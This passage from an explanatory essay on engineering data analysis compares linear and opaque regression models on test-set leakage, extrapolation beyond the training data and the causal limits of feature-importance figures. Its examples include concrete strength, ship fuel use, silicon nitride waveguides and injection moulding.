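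The five models selected for further work were all ensembles, with test errors below 30 MPa, while ridge regression and LASSO had errors of about 31 MPa. All of these errors are large, and removing or correcting one row might have changed the selection, so checking that row would have been more useful than choosing between the models.

*Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) used the 1,030-row concrete table but tested on 206 samples "with no outliers". That may suit the paper's purpose, but its test error can't be compared with one from a test set that kept the difficult mixes.

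Small test sets add uncertainty that most papers don't report. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard error of an RMSE is about RMSE/√(2n), where n is the number of test cases. With 40 battery cells, that is 11% of the RMSE, so the six-input linear model's error of 173 cycles has a 95% interval of roughly 134 to 212, which includes the convolutional network's error of 204. Comparing the two models' errors cell by cell would be a more sensitive test, because both models are tested on the same difficult cells.

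Leakage usually favours opaque models. Yeh's table contains many concrete recipes several times, tested at different ages. A random split puts results for the same recipe in both the training and test sets, much as it did with the twin waveguides. A flexible model can then predict a test result from the same recipe's training results, adjusted for age. Holding out whole recipes would show how much of boosting's advantage remains without this leakage.

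Copying results from earlier work can introduce mistakes. The battery table by Zhang and colleagues repeats many of the scores that Attia and colleagues published, but it swaps the scores for two linear methods, principal components regression and partial least squares. The swap doesn't affect the paper's main result, but rerunning the baselines would have exposed it.

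## Does the accuracy advantage survive in new conditions?

Most of the accuracy figures in the previous section come from random splits, where the test rows closely resemble the training rows. Engineers often need predictions for less familiar cases, such as an alloy nobody has made yet, a load 20% above the highest one tested, or a plant other than the one where the model was developed. In these cases the accuracy advantage of opaque models often shrinks and sometimes disappears, but linear models can fail badly too.

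### Why random splits miss the problem

Materials data tend to cluster. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a commercial platform for developing materials, points out that scientists measure many small variations around a few successful parent materials. A random train-test split therefore tests how well a model interpolates between known materials, while discovery often requires predictions for chemistries that the data barely cover.

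*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 142 tables called BeyondArena, used two datasets with grouped rows to compare random splits with splits that keep whole groups out of the training data. On one dataset, a set of molecules, almost every model had zero error under a random split, but the task became much harder when whole groups were held out. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of split, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for the molecules and 0.49 for the other dataset. A random split can therefore lead an engineer to choose the wrong model and expect too much of it.

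The right way to split the data depends on how new cases will differ from the training data, because a model could handle one kind of difference and fail on another. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) sorted materials into 139 groups by host composition and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. *Unveiling the critical factors in crystal structure graph representation* (2025) held out the 10% of materials with the highest values of the target property, because designers usually want something better than existing materials.

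### What each model does beyond its data

Suppose an engineer measures the drag on a part at evenly spaced speeds up to some limit, and needs the drag at twice that limit. Drag grows with the square of speed, so if speed and drag both equal 1 at the limit, the drag at twice the limit is 4.

| Model | Predicted drag at twice the tested speed |
|---|---|
| Tree, random forest or boosted trees | About 1 |
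| Straight line in speed | 1.83 |
| Neural network that continues at its final slope | About 3 |
| Straight line in log speed and log drag | 4 |

Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) explain in *Modeling Shipping Emissions* that a tree puts every case beyond the training range into its outermost group, so the prediction stays at the value learned at the edge. Forests and boosted ensembles do the same because they only add or average trees.

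Outside the range of their training data, many neural networks' predictions eventually follow a straight line, but its slope depends on the training run. Networks with saturating units level off instead. The predictions of a support vector model with a radial kernel return to a constant, because the kernel gives a distant case almost no similarity to the stored ones.

The log-log line predicts drag correctly only because its form matches the physics. If drag stopped rising at the limit, the trees would be right and the log-log line would predict four times the actual drag.

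In a similar experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained models on noisy values of y = x² for x between 1 and 2, and tested them between 2 and 10. A line fitted to log y against log x had an average error of 3.2% of the average outcome, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. A line fitted to log y against x, which assumes exponential growth, had an error of 3.2% within the training range but above 9,999% in the test range. A readable model with the wrong transformation therefore extrapolated far worse than the network.

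Data from inside the training range may not be enough to show which transformation is right. Suppose two candidate curves typically differ by ε over that range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n measurements. Aguilar and colleagues proved that no selection method, including cross-validation, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of choosing correctly whichever curve is true, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and curves that differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the limit is Φ(0.5), or 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

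Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks, behave less predictably. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine methods on tables generated from arithmetic problems, with test outcomes outside the training range. The tree ensembles could not predict above the training maximum, whereas TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend with a median R² of 0.76. However, in the x² experiment, which tested inputs up to five times the largest training input, a version of TabPFN stayed within the range of the training outcomes and had an error of 85.4%, even with logarithms.

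Smooth, flexible regressions can sometimes extrapolate through a change in physical behaviour. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) trained models on one side of a phase transition and tested them on the other. Polynomial and kernel regression had lower errors than a neural network on four of five targets. The network had the lowest error of any method on the fifth, which involved convection in a heated fluid.

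### A benchmark with whole clusters held out

Muckley and colleagues compared how well models predict under random splits and under extrapolation. Their nine datasets had between 158 and 4,175 rows and covered outcomes such as melting temperature, aerofoil noise and fish weight. They split each dataset ten times at random. For ten more splits, they used an algorithm to group rows with similar inputs into 3 to 10 clusters, then assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing.

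The readable model was a straight line with a single input. For each split, the researchers chose this input from 500,000 random products, using the same search that had produced the concrete formula. The search selected it based on its correlation with the outcome in the validation set. The researchers then fitted the line on the training set and compared it with a random forest and a small neural network, both of which used default settings and all the original columns.

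The scaled error in the table is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes.

| Type of split | Median error, line | Median error, opaque models | Splits won by opaque models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The gap nearly closed, mostly because the opaque models got worse. Their error more than doubled, while the line's rose by about a fifth.

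However, neither model predicted the new clusters well. Predicting the test set's mean for every case would give a scaled error of 1, and errors of 0.81 and 0.77 correspond to an R² of only 0.34 and 0.41. Some of the increase in error may come from the scaling, since a cluster of similar cases probably has a narrower range of outcomes. That would inflate both models' errors equally, so it doesn't explain why the gap closed.

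The result also varied by dataset. For fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, the line almost always beat the opaque models on new clusters. The engineered inputs in those datasets had an r² above 0.85 with the outcome, so a single product captured most of the relationship.

The comparison probably favours the linear model. In the journal version, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) say they left the opaque models untuned because tuning often improves predictions near the training data but worsens extrapolation. That is a reasonable objection to tuning on random folds, but they could have tuned the forest and network on the validation clusters. The program used those clusters to choose the linear model's input, so that input had already been tested on unfamiliar data, an advantage the forest and network did not have.

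Muckley and colleagues also gave the opaque models the engineered input along with the original columns. In most cases, this improved the models' extrapolation or left it unchanged, so finding a good physical input is worthwhile even for an engineer who plans to use a forest.

### Tests with tuned rivals

BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, is less favourable to simple models. It tunes the conventional models and includes 18 datasets whose test sets hold out whole groups. A tuned ensemble of neural networks ranked first on those datasets, but only 18 of the 351 pairwise comparisons between methods were statistically significant, so most of the order below first place is uncertain. Linear models ranked near the bottom across the full benchmark, but 103 of its 142 datasets use random splits, and nobody searched for engineered inputs as Muckley and colleagues did.

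The foundation models in BeyondArena did relatively badly on grouped data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a newer version of TabPFN matches the best competing models on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows. On some of these datasets, the newer version received the group label as an input. The original benchmark had removed that label, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

A more flexible model clearly helped in one chemistry study. *Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry* (2025) trained models on boron compounds with one molecular scaffold and tested them on compounds with another. The simple models predicted poorly, while a neural network predicted the compounds' strength as acids reasonably well, with an average error of 24.1 kJ/mol.

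Kasahara and colleagues found the opposite for ships when they predicted annual fuel consumption using 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers and 1,036 for container ships. Some models only rescaled the standard engineering formula, in which engine power rises with the cube of speed. Others estimated the coefficients inside that formula. The most flexible were tuned machine-learning models without a fixed formula. When they trained the models on 2019 and 2020 and tested them on 2021, every fitted model's total was within a few percent of reported consumption.

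They then trained the models on one type of ship and predicted fuel use for the other. Models that adjusted the engineering formula with only two parameters were still within a few percent, but more flexible models generally had larger errors. Tree ensembles trained on the slower bulk carriers predicted far too little fuel for container ships, and those trained on container ships predicted far too much for bulk carriers.

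Being linear did not by itself keep a model accurate in new conditions. Linear models without the formula's fixed structure underestimated fuel use in both directions, and a regression that freely estimated the formula's coefficients did worse than one with a physical constraint on them. The original formula was not always best either. When the researchers held out the slowest or fastest quarter of the bulk carriers, models that estimated the effect of speed from data did considerably better than models that kept the cube law.

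In manufacturing, physical knowledge can help a model extrapolate even when it is stated only in words. *Large Language Models for Extrapolative Modeling of Manufacturing Processes* (2025) used small experimental datasets on which conventional machine learning often had a negative R² outside the training range. A language model did better when it combined the data with statements from the literature, for example that a microchannel gets wider as laser power increases.

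### When leaving out the curve helps

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, derive a condition under which a linear model predicts more accurately than a flexible one in a new setting. They divide the true average outcome into a linear part ℓ, which is the same in the training and new settings, and a nonlinear remainder, which is g₁ in the training setting and g₂ in the new one. An ideal linear model predicts ℓ, while an ideal flexible model has learned the whole training relationship and predicts ℓ + g₁.

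In the new setting the truth is ℓ + g₂. The linear model misses g₂ and the flexible model misses g₂ − g₁, so their mean squared errors are

- linear: mean(g₂²) + noise
- flexible: mean((g₂ − g₁)²) + noise.

Expanding the square and subtracting the first error from the second gives

flexible − linear = mean(g₁²) − 2·mean(g₁g₂) = mean(g₁²)·(1 − 2A),

where A = mean(g₁g₂)/mean(g₁²) measures how much of the learned nonlinear part carries over. The linear model has the lower error whenever A is below one half.

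Suppose g₁ has a mean square of 1 MPa² in a model of steel strength. On new cases from the training plant, A is 1, so the flexible model's mean squared error is 1 MPa² lower than the linear model's, and a test on a random split will correctly show that it is more accurate. At a second plant, where A is 0.3, the flexible model's error is higher by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 MPa². If g₂ is 0.3 times g₁, the linear model's error includes 0.09 MPa² from omitting g₂, while the flexible model's includes 0.7² = 0.49 MPa² from using g₁ in place of g₂.

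Real models also have estimation error because their training data are limited. If this adds 0.3 to the flexible model's squared error and 0.1 to the linear model's, the flexible model is worse by 0.6 instead of 0.4. The break-even value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the linear model would be more accurate even if 55% of the curve carried over.

By the same algebra, a model that keeps only part of the learned curve can have a lower error than both the linear model and the model with the full curve. Before estimation error, the squared error of a model that keeps a fraction c of the curve differs from the linear model's by c² − 2cA, which is lowest when c equals A. At the second plant, keeping 30% of the curve would give an error 0.09 below the linear model's. An engineer won't know A in advance but can use data from several plants to estimate how much of the curve to keep.

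Lin and colleagues trace low carry-over to unrecorded factors. Suppose the first steel plant uses its highest furnace temperatures only for batches with a lot of scrap metal, and doesn't record the scrap content. A flexible model fitted to its data will show a sharp drop in strength at high temperature. The same drop won't appear at a second plant that doesn't follow this practice, even if temperature and scrap affect steel identically at both.

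Published data can contain similar cues. *Clever Materials* (2026) found, across five prediction tasks, that chemical descriptors can reveal bibliographic information about the source of a measurement. In some tasks, that information alone predicted the property almost as well as a conventional model. The effect was absent for battery capacity. A model that relies on such a cue may do well on data from papers like those it was trained on but fail on a new material.

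### Where that argument fails

The proposition assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, that the linear part doesn't change, and that the nonlinear part contains no linear trend. It also assumes that the noise averages zero at every input value. The version with estimation error also assumes that fitting errors are, on average, unrelated to the parts each model misses.

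The first assumption rules out a new range of inputs, so the result applies to a second plant that runs the same recipes, but not directly to a load above the tested maximum. The result also can't by itself explain the benchmark by Muckley and colleagues, because their clusters differed in their inputs by design.

If curvature comes from stable physics, most of it will carry over to new conditions, and leaving it out only adds error. In the drag example, the best straight line through the tested speeds has a slope of 1, but the true average slope between the top tested speed and twice that speed is 3. The line is therefore badly wrong at high speeds, even though the law of drag hasn't changed.

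A linear relationship can also shift. If the second plant's thermometer reads 20 °C too high, or its furnace heats the metal less evenly, a linear model fitted at the first plant will have the wrong constant or slope. The unrecorded scrap could cause the same problem, since part of its effect at the first plant would appear as a downward slope in temperature. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a linear model as a cautious choice when little is known about how conditions will change, and favour flexible models when data from many settings show that the curve is stable.

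### Testing for new conditions

For tests on whole held-out plants, alloys or machines, Lin and colleagues recommend comparing models of gradually increasing complexity and reporting both the average error and the error in each setting, including the worst. An engineer should also tune the models on grouped folds. In BeyondArena, this clearly improved the linear models and one type of boosting on grouped and time-ordered data.

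The number of groups limits how much such a test can show. Five alloys give only five independent comparisons, however many samples each has. If two models were equally good, one of them would still win on all five about one time in 16.

When no suitable group is available, the engineer can at least check how far a new case lies from the training data. Kasahara and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between inputs into account. For two standardised inputs with correlation r, its square is

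D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − r²).

In the moulding example, temperature and pressure had a correlation of 0.95. A run with both inputs one standard deviation above average has a D² of about 1. If temperature is one standard deviation above average and pressure is one below, D² is 40. Checking each input's range separately would miss this unusual combination, because each setting is ordinary by itself.

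A large distance from the training data suggests that a prediction may be unreliable, but a small distance doesn't guarantee a good one. In the ship study, the distances flagged 90% of bulk carriers and all container ships as unusual when the flexible models had been trained only on the other type. However, the distances corresponded poorly to the tree models' errors when the data were split by size, distance travelled or speed.

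A few measurements just beyond the training range can be more informative than many inside it. In the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, the quadratic and exponential curves differed by at most about one standard deviation of the noise between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 2.5 they predict 6.25 and 8, a difference of almost nine standard deviations, so one measurement there would be enough to choose between them.

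## When can an importance figure tell a designer what to change?

A model can predict accurately, even in a new plant, and still be a poor guide to which setting to change. Good predictions only require the inputs and the outcome to keep varying together as they did in the training data. A designer who changes one input on purpose breaks that pattern, and the result then depends on how the inputs affect each other and the outcome.

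### Three meanings of "important"

Suppose a factory dries a powder and sells it in bags filled to a fixed volume. Each extra percentage point of moisture in the raw feed adds 0.5 points to the moisture of the finished powder, and each extra degree in the dryer removes 0.2 points. The operators check the feed's moisture by hand and raise the dryer temperature by 2.5 °C for every extra point, which exactly cancels the effect of the wetter feed. Humid weather and other disturbances still make some powder wetter, which makes its bags heavier. The factory's database records dryer temperature and bag weight but not feed moisture.

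A model trained on this database would predict moisture from bag weight, not dryer temperature. But the temperature setting controls moisture, and putting less powder in each bag would not make the powder drier.

| Question | Dryer temperature | Bag weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | No | Yes |
| Does it vary with product moisture in the records? | No | Yes |
| Would changing it change product moisture? | Yes | No |

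In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define zero importance separately for each of these questions. For the model, an input has zero importance if the prediction never depends on it. For the data, it has zero importance if it is statistically independent of the outcome, either alone or given the other inputs. For cause and effect, it has zero importance if setting it to a different value would not change the distribution of the outcome. They advise against substituting one importance method for another, or benchmarking two methods against each other, unless both target the same definition.

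Permutation importance and marginal SHAP describe the model. Marginal SHAP is also commonly called "interventional" SHAP, which can obscure this. Sarpong and Commey explain that marginal SHAP measures how the prediction would change if an input were forced to a baseline value. They add that using it to reason about causes assumes that people can change the inputs independently of each other. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), which studies a form of permutation importance, likewise distinguishes intervening on a model's data from intervening on the process in nature.

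An input's importance to a model reflects its effect on the outcome only when the model matches the true average response and no unrecorded factor influences both the input and the outcome. Even then, the importance of a yes-or-no input such as "coated" combines four quantities: how evenly the data divide between coated and uncoated parts, how much of the outcome remains unexplained, the size of the coating's average effect, and how much that effect varies between parts. A designer would still need to know the effect itself, including whether it raises or lowers the outcome.

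### Why plant records mislead

Operators seldom compensate exactly. If they raise the dryer by only 2 °C for each extra point of feed moisture, the powder ends up 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points wetter. In the records, moisture therefore rises by 0.1 points whenever temperature rises by 2 °C, so a regression gives temperature a coefficient of +0.05 points per degree, although the true effect is −0.2. A forest or neural network would learn the same misleading pattern, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

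This is the same bias from a missing input as in the moulding example. If y = βx + u, where u collects every influence that the model leaves out, the fitted slope approaches

β + Cov(x, u)/Var(x).

For the dryer, the second term is +0.25, which outweighs the true effect of −0.2. Recording the feed moisture would remove this error if the operators sometimes depart from their rule. If they followed it perfectly, temperature and feed moisture would be exactly collinear, and no analysis could separate their effects.

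Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warned that a regression on happenstance data, the records of a plant's normal operation, may predict future values well and still be "totally misleading" about causes. The process-analysis company ProSensus (2008) says in its slides that monitoring a process, or estimating a quantity that is not measured directly, needs no causal model, but optimisation and control do need one. It adds that an empirical model is causal for an input only if that input varied independently in the data.

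ProSensus adds that latent variable models, which compress many correlated inputs into a few combinations, do give the causal effect of changing the inputs together in those combinations. This is like reporting one joint effect for the moulding machine's temperature and pressure. It works if the operators' reasons for changing the two together had nothing to do with the product. It would fail in the dryer, where an unrecorded property of the feed caused the temperature changes.

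In *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes*, Ziletti (2026) measured how often such problems lead to the wrong input. The benchmark simulates 1,190 batch plants with known causes. They can include control loops, unrecorded raw-material properties, and readings that respond to the product instead of affecting it. On average, a plant has between two and three direct causes among about 22 candidate inputs.

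The input most strongly correlated with the outcome was a direct cause in 64% of the plants, compared with 13% for a random choice. In a third of the plants, it was a reading that the outcome influenced, like the bag weight. When the simulation combined a faint signal, strong hidden common causes and inputs that act only jointly, the most correlated input was a direct cause in only 16% of plants. PCMCI+, a more careful method, uses time order and tests whether each link remains after accounting for the other inputs. It succeeded in 78% of all plants. In these difficult plants, it succeeded in 41% and selected nothing in 31%.

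These scores are somewhat stricter than a designer needs. Ziletti counts an input as wrong if it affects the outcome only through another recorded input, even though changing it would still change the product. The benchmark also didn't test SHAP or forest importance, but those methods use the same records and don't distinguish causes from consequences.

The sign of an importance figure can mislead, as can its ranking. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A model that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrates gives carbohydrates a negative Shapley value when the patient has eaten a lot, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. The value is negative because a large breakfast explains a high glucose reading, which makes diabetes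 a less likely explanation.

Their remedy is to calculate what the outcome would be if someone had set the other inputs to given values, instead of just observing those values. In this example, the importance of carbohydrates falls to zero, as it should. The calculation requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and an engineer has to supply it from outside the data.

### What a designed experiment changes

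Box (1990), in *Quality Improvement*, traces the standard solution to the statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1919 Fisher began analysing about seventy years of wheat yields and rainfall at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, where many disturbances had affected the harvests. Growing wheat in a laboratory would have removed the disturbances, but the results might not have applied to a farmer's field. Fisher instead experimented in the field and controlled how he assigned treatments to plots.

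The most important step is randomisation. Suppose the dryer's operators toss a coin before each batch to choose between 70 °C and 80 °C. Feed moisture then has no systematic connection with temperature, so the term Cov(x, u)/Var(x) averages zero. The hotter batches come out about 2 points drier, and a regression gives a coefficient close to the true −0.2 points per degree, even if nobody measures the feed moisture or knows that it matters.

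If the engineers also want to test airflow, they can run each temperature equally often with each airflow. This balance makes temperature and airflow uncorrelated, and every run helps to estimate both effects. With 16 runs, each effect is estimated by comparing eight runs with the other eight. Changing one setting at a time would take 24 runs for the same precision (eight at the baseline, eight hotter and eight with more air) and could not reveal an interaction.

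The experiment therefore lets an engineer read a coefficient as an effect, whatever model comes afterwards. The engineer could fit a forest to the same dryer runs, compare its predictions at 70 °C and 80 °C, and get another estimate of the same effect. Either estimate applies only to the range tested. Box also notes that the best conditions for a full-scale process almost always differ somewhat from those found on a small scale.

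### The waveguide study

The data Utama and colleagues collected on silicon nitride waveguides are close to those from a designed experiment. Length ranged from 1.8 to 13 cm, and the other four inputs, including polarisation (TE or TM), had two levels each. The 210 devices were spread almost equally over these levels, so the five inputs were nearly uncorrelated. No operator adjusted one input in response to another.

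The team compared the models by ten-fold nested cross-validation with 50 repetitions. The table gives each model's RMSE with its 95% interval.

| Model | RMSE, dB | Upper end of interval, dB |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, no interactions | 3.70 ± 0.52 | 4.22 |
| Regression, all interactions | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Regression, seven selected terms | 1.15 ± 0.18 | 1.33 |
| LASSO | 1.14 ± 0.24 | 1.38 |
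| Neural network | 1.27 ± 0.58 | 1.85 |
| Support vector regression, radial kernel | 1.38 ± 0.57 | 1.95 |
| Random forest | 1.63 ± 1.06 | 2.69 |
| Single decision tree | 1.91 ± 1.44 | 3.35 |

In the seven-term equation, the terms that contain length describe propagation loss, which builds up along the guide. The 4.3 dB constant is coupling loss, which occurs where the optical fibres meet the chip. Adding the length terms gives the propagation loss of an unpolished guide in each condition.

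| Polarisation | 1550 nm | 1600 nm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TE | 3.44 dB/cm | 1.10 dB/cm | 2.34 dB/cm |
| TM | 2.39 dB/cm | 0.90 dB/cm | 1.49 dB/cm |

At 1550 nm in TE, the 5 cm guide from the earlier example loses 21.5 dB and transmits 0.7% of the light. At 1600 nm it loses 9.8 dB and transmits about 10%. The equation also predicts that changing the wavelength helps less in TM, where the loss is already lower.

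The random forest gave length an importance of 51% and wavelength 42%. An engineer could not use these figures to calculate the loss of a 5 cm guide or work out which wavelength is better. They also depend on the range of lengths the team tested. If every guide had been between 4 and 6 cm long, the seven-term equation implies that length would account for less than 5% of the predicted variance, even though the loss per centimetre would be the same.

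Propagation loss in TE is about two thirds lower at 1600 nm than at 1550 nm, which suggested a cause that depends on wavelength. The team already knew that the nitrogen-hydrogen bonds described earlier were one such cause, and that other studies had reduced their absorption by heating silicon nitride above 1000 °C. If the bonds caused all the extra loss, removing them would reduce the loss by about 2.3 dB per centimetre.

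In the trial, an hour at 1050 °C cut the propagation loss at 1550 nm by about 2 dB per centimetre. Heating wasn't one of the regression's five inputs, so the regression alone could not have predicted its effect. The coefficient indicated how large the gain could be, but the idea of using heat came from physics.

The coupling loss rose slightly and varied more between devices, which could be a problem for precision applications. But coupling loss occurs only at the ends of the guide, while the reduction in loss along the guide grows with its length. Even the shortest guide in the study, at 1.8 cm, would lose about 3.6 dB less along its length, so the treatment would be worthwhile unless the coupling loss rose by more than that.

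### Weaknesses of the waveguide case

The regression's error is only 0.12 dB lower than the neural network's, and its interval (0.97 to 1.33 dB) lies entirely within the network's (0.69 to 1.85 dB). Utama and colleagues point out that overlapping intervals don't prove two models equal, and they prefer the regression because its error is more consistent. That is a reasonable basis for choosing it, but they also say that they left many network designs untried, so a better-tuned network might have matched the regression.

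Regression did well only after the team gave it a suitable form. Without interaction terms, it had the largest error of any model. Physically, loss in decibels grows in proportion to length, so any variable that changes the material's absorption should appear multiplied by length. Five of the six terms besides the constant do contain length. The team also used its knowledge of the devices to leave out squares and higher powers. The other models had to learn this structure from data on 210 devices.

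An engineer could have found the main result without comparing any models. In the standard cutback technique, engineers measure waveguides of several lengths and fit a straight line, whose slope is the propagation loss. Repeating this at each wavelength would have revealed the same difference. Utama and colleagues also concede that the tree models could have given equally interpretable results, though with larger errors. An engineer who compared the forest's predictions for long and short waveguides at both wavelengths would probably also have decided to use an oven.

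The absorption mechanism and its treatment were already in the literature, so the study is better evidence that coefficients help engineers choose among known remedies than that coefficients reveal new physics. The team might have had much more trouble with an unfamiliar cause.

The team rejected any device that lost more than 40 dB as defective, which removed under 5% of the total. By the fitted equation, however, a sound, narrow, unpolished guide longer than about 10.4 cm would also lose more than 40 dB at 1550 nm in TE. The rule may therefore have removed some ordinary long guides and kept only the unusually good ones, which would make the estimated coefficient of 3.44 dB/cm slightly too low.

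The other detail is that the factory polishes whole wafers, and devices from one wafer share everything else that happened to it. If the polished devices came from only a few wafers, the polishing coefficient could partly reflect other differences between wafers, and its reported uncertainty of 0.01 dB/cm would be far too small. The wavelength comparison doesn't have this problem, because wavelength is set during measurement rather than manufacturing.

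### Choosing settings from past parts

Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to use feature importance to choose process changes from production records alone. Their data covered 7,990 car windscreen mouldings made over five weeks in 2020, with 16 controllable inputs. They trained boosted trees on half of the parts and selected the inputs with the largest average SHAP values. They then recommended a range for each input based on plots of the predictions against it. They report that the defect rate fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with ranges from XGBoost and to 0.13% with ranges from LightGBM.

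These figures come from parts the machine had already made, not from running it at the recommended settings. Hong and colleagues took the other half of the parts, kept those made within the ranges, and counted the defects. For XGBoost, 2 of 971 parts were defective, compared with 40 of all 3,995. Unless defects come in runs, that difference is probably too large to be chance, but the settings may not have caused it. A good lot of resin, or a week just after maintenance, could have produced both the in-range readings and the low defect rate.

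Two of the LightGBM recommendations covered conditions under which no test parts were made, so the defect rate under those conditions is unknown. Hong and colleagues nevertheless take the absence of test parts as a sign that defective products do not occur there.

The models were also weaker than their 99.02% accuracy suggests. Each classified 3,956 of the 3,995 test parts correctly, only one more than a rule that calls every part good. They had learned something, since they flagged 15 of the 40 defective parts with 14 false alarms. But they missed the other 25, which makes them a weak basis for choosing seven settings.

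Checking the units would also have revealed a possible error in the screw speed data. In the study's sample rows, the average screw speed is about 292 and the maximum is about 31, supposedly in the same unit, but an average cannot exceed a maximum. The recommended range for the average, 29 to 293, suggests that some records have a misplaced decimal point. If the error affected only part of the five weeks, the trees could have used it to tell one production period from another, and the importance figure would reflect that error rather than any effect of screw speed.

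The factory could have run a proper trial. It would have needed about 1,500 parts at the old settings and 1,500 at the new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 1.00% to 0.21%. That is less than two weeks of production at the recorded rate. Switching between the old and new settings in random order would have kept a good batch of resin from making either look better than it was.

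### Opposite signs for one concrete column

Naser describes a case where two explanations of the same prediction differ on the direction of an input's effect. A random forest was trained on data from more than 140 fire tests of reinforced concrete columns to predict fire resistance, the number of minutes a column lasts in a standard fire. The eight inputs included width, length, load, steel strength and eccentricity (the distance between the line of the load and the column's axis). The model had an R² of 0.89 in training and 0.75 in testing, with a test RMSE of about 43 minutes.

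SHAP and LIME gave some inputs opposite signs for a column 330 mm wide and 3.4 m long, which had a load of 2,800 kN at an eccentricity of 15 mm and a fire resistance of 124 minutes. A designer who wanted to increase its fire resistance would not know whether to raise or lower those inputs. Naser searched for columns where the two methods disagreed, so the example shows that such conflicts occur but not how often.

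Two methods can give opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose each extra millimetre of eccentricity reduces fire resistance by one minute and the average eccentricity in the data is 20 mm. At 15 mm, this column resists fire for 5 minutes longer than it would at the average, so the SHAP value is +5 minutes. A method that estimates the slope gives −1 minute per millimetre. Both figures mean that less eccentricity is better. Ragodos and colleagues point out that for a linear model, a SHAP value has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the input is below its mean.

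The sign of a LIME coefficient doesn't always show the direction of a slope either. By default, LIME divides each numerical input into four groups of values, and its coefficient compares the group containing the case being explained with the other groups. The coefficient comes close to estimating a slope only when this grouping is switched off. An engineer who compares SHAP with LIME therefore needs to know LIME's settings before treating a disagreement as a warning.

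Naser recommends combining several explanation methods and weighing them against physical knowledge, but there is little support for combining methods. When Ragodos and colleagues combined SHAP and LIME explanations of one model, the result was not reliably closer to the true effects. Dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean worked better, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models, but neither eliminated the error.

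Physical checks are more promising, but the column study also shows how they can go wrong. For a different column, SHAP found that eccentricity lowers fire resistance, and Naser says this agrees with the mechanics. For the 330 mm column, however, Naser lists a reduction due to eccentricity among effects described as "unrealistic". The earlier judgement is better. An off-centre load bends a column as well as compressing it, and here the bending moment is 2,800 kN × 0.015 m = 42 kN·m. A column that already has to resist bending has less strength to spare as the fire weakens it.

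Replacing the forest with a regression would have made SHAP and LIME unnecessary, even if they still disagreed on signs, because a designer could read the direction of each effect from its coefficient. The coefficients would still not be causal. The fire tests are a collection of results, and if laboratories tended to test strong concrete under heavy loads, for instance, the effects of strength and load would be hard to separate. The waveguide coefficients are easier to trust mainly because the team varied its inputs evenly.

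### Checks before changing a design

The contradictory conclusions about eccentricity suggest writing down the expected sign of each effect, with a reason, before fitting the model. Otherwise it is easy to find a physical explanation for whatever sign appears. Engineers should investigate a surprising sign before deciding whether to trust it, because if they reject every surprise, they can learn only what is already known. Common explanations include a control loop, a reading taken after the outcome, a suppressor variable and an unrecorded change in material. If none of these fits, the effect may be real and worth testing.

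The next check is to multiply the effect by a change that someone could actually make, and see whether the result is possible in its units and size. The waveguide equation passes because it gives a positive propagation loss, between 0.60 and 3.44 dB/cm, for all eight combinations of wavelength, polarisation and polishing. A negative loss would mean that a passive strip of silicon nitride amplifies light, which it cannot do.

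The proposed change also has to be something the factory can make or buy. In another example, Naser used an optimisation program to design a concrete-filled steel tube that would resist fire for at least two hours. The resulting design had a diameter of 380 mm and a predicted resistance of 137 minutes. It met every constraint in the program, but no standard tube has that diameter.

The last check is to change the input and measure the outcome. Comparing two settings takes roughly 16σ²/Δ² runs at each, where σ is the scatter between runs and Δ is the expected effect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Polishing should save 1.5 dB on a 5 cm guide, and the seven-term equation's error of 1.15 dB is a fair guess at the scatter, so about ten polished and ten unpolished guides should be enough. Each group should come from several wafers, because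 one polished wafer and one unpolished wafer would give only one independent comparison.

Operators of a running plant may not be able to risk a large change that could spoil the product. Box developed evolutionary operation for this situation. Operators make small, planned changes around the current best settings and average the results over many batches. The plant can keep selling its product while they collect evidence about which way to move the settings.

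Small changes take many runs to test, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If the moisture of the dried powder varies by 1 point between batches, testing a 10 °C difference in dryer temperature would take about four batches at each setting, while a cautious 2 °C difference would take about 100.

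## Can one model be both flexible and readable?

Engineers can model curved effects and still see each one. On the concrete strength data, an explainable boosting machine closed most of the accuracy gap between a linear model and the best ensembles while remaining a set of curves that a person can inspect. Other methods search for a formula or fit a different line to each part of the data. Each of these methods gives up something that makes an ordinary regression easy to read.

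### One curve for each input

A generalised additive model replaces each straight-line term of a regression with a curve:

y = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

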